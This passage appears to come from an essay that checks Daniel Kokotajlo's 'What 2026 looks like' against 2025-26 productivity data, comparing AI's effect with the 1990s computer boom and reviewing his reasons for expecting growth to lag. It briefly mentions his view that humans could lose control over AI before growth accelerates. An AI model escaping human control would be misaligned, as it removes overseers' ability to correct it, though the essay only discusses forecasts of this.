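Other evidence gives the optimists more support. *Q1 2026*, a note from Britain's Productivity Institute, puts the current trend in US productivity growth at 2.5% a year and says this would rival the strong growth of 1997 to 2005 if it continued. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software, which also provides the best evidence from individual firms.

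But a boom in one sector has a limited effect on overall productivity growth. If the sector produces 6% of business output and its productivity growth rises by 5 percentage points, overall productivity growth rises by 0.3 points. Part of that increase may come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These companies have high revenue and few employees, so they can raise the sector's productivity even if their customers gain nothing.

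Managers increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although the effect isn't clear in aggregate data. Managers who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to say it works, so these statements are weak evidence.

There are several other plausible causes of the faster growth:

- Firms may be making better use of the buildings and machines they already have. This is the conclusion of an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, described in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).
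- Firms may have shed surplus staff or hours left over from the pandemic. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour then rises without any new technology.
- Heavy investment may have given each worker more equipment. The bank BMO mentions factories, clean energy and infrastructure as well as semiconductors.
- Workers moved from less productive industries, such as hospitality and some kinds of retail, to more productive ones. BMO dates this shift to the pandemic and its aftermath.

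None of these explanations excludes a contribution from AI. Comparing industries separates them better than looking at the national total, because a general improvement in the economy should affect heavy and light users of AI alike. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) made this comparison for the Kansas City Fed. Industries that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but a small set of industries accounted for most of the national pickup, and AI adoption explained little of it. The link also doesn't prove causation, since industries already improving quickly may be quicker to adopt new tools.

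Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it largely leaves out the more capable agents released since. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, accepts their finding, though he expects large gains later.

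On this evidence, AI may have added 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to US productivity growth in 2025 and perhaps more in 2026, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement since 2019.

### The comparison with the Internet

"What 2026 looks like" compares AI products with the Internet, which it says did not accelerate world growth. The comparison is reasonable for the world as a whole, since economists mostly attribute the faster world growth of the 2000s to rapid development in China and other emerging economies.

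In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Rogelberg (2026) reports that US productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, despite decades of progress in computing. From about 1995 to 2004, it averaged close to 3% a year, roughly twice its rate in the 1980s and early 1990s.

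Economists credit information technology with much of that surge. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve Board, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using computers, software and communications equipment. The Internet was only part of this. The surge began just as the public was starting to use the Web, too early for online business to have caused it. Rapid progress by chipmakers explained a good deal of the acceleration.

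The American surge would barely have shown in world figures. If it raised US growth by 1.5 percentage points, and the US made up about a fifth of the world economy by purchasing power, it raised world growth by about 0.3 points. A technology can therefore greatly raise productivity in the leading country for a decade without visibly accelerating the world economy. Kokotajlo's sentence is correct as written, but it does not imply that the Internet and computers had no effect on growth.

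The BLS's figures show how the two booms differed up to 2024, the latest year with details for each type of capital:

| Measure | 1990–2000 | 2007–19 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the stock of computers and related equipment | 28.6% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Contribution of information-processing equipment to productivity growth | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Contribution of software and other intellectual property, excluding research | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

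In the 1990s, businesses throughout the economy bought computers that were improving very fast. In 2024, equipment contributed less to productivity growth than it had even in the slow years after 2007. The largest increases in data-centre spending came after 2024, so its contribution should be higher in 2025 and 2026. The figures will still differ from those of the 1990s, because a few companies own most of the new machines and other firms rent them.

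The history of computers also suggests why a coming surge can't be ruled out. Productivity growth surged in 1995, about eight years after Solow's remark, and only four years have passed since ChatGPT came out. Federal Reserve researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) say that the start of a long period of high growth usually becomes obvious only in hindsight. But the 1995 surge didn't last, and productivity growth fell back in the mid-2000s while Internet use was still spreading.

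### Were Kokotajlo's reasons right?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued against the common practice of judging how close transformative AI was by its effect on economic growth. He also argued against the common definition of a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year.

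Daniel Kokotajlo thought that faster growth and a loss of human control over AI might depend on different abilities, and that growth would probably come later. The evidence supports some of his reasons for the delay much better than others.

Cost is so far the weakest explanation for AI's small effect on output. The idea was that new abilities might first appear in systems too expensive to replace workers. But developers quickly offered their best models to the public at low prices, and the software company that He and colleagues studied spent little on AI compared with its engineers' pay. Cost does matter for some long tasks, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it doesn't explain why cheap chatbots with a billion users have had so little effect.

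Kokotajlo also expected delays while companies designed products, tested them and built factories. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that AI would have much shorter product cycles than earlier technologies, and he therefore expected growth to accelerate before any point of no return. Christiano was right about the short cycles. Customers did not have to build factories to use chatbots, and developers released new versions every few months. But the short cycles have not yet produced the faster growth he expected.

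Kokotajlo's point about established institutions has held up best. He wrote that new products might have to compete with organisations that had already paid their fixed costs and were protected by barriers to entry. The studies of firms show a slightly different pattern, in which established companies adopt AI themselves but are slow to change the work around it. At the software company, for example, AI seems to have helped much less in older projects than in newer ones.

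In the story, many AI applications don't work in 2023, and assistants become useful for serious economic tasks only in 2026. Tools that barely work can't raise GDP, so the story's claim about 2024 doesn't depend on the essay's arguments about delay. Those arguments matter for 2026, when useful assistants exist but growth remains normal.

Normal growth was also the default expectation, so predicting it correctly is only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's views. Suppose he gave a 5% chance of a visible acceleration by 2026 and another forecaster gave 30%. Normal growth would then be only about 1.4 times as likely under his forecast as under the other (0.95 versus 0.70).

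The prediction stood out more among people who expected very advanced AI soon. In the essay, Kokotajlo described hearing that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see nearly a 50% chance of world growth reaching 8% a year by 2025. When he wrote the story, his median date for very advanced AI was around 2029, so by that reasoning he should have forecast an economic boom. He rejected the argument, and the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. He deserves some credit for seeing that AI could improve rapidly and attract many users before it changed economic growth, but the growth figures can't confirm his further claim that AI could also become dangerous before then.
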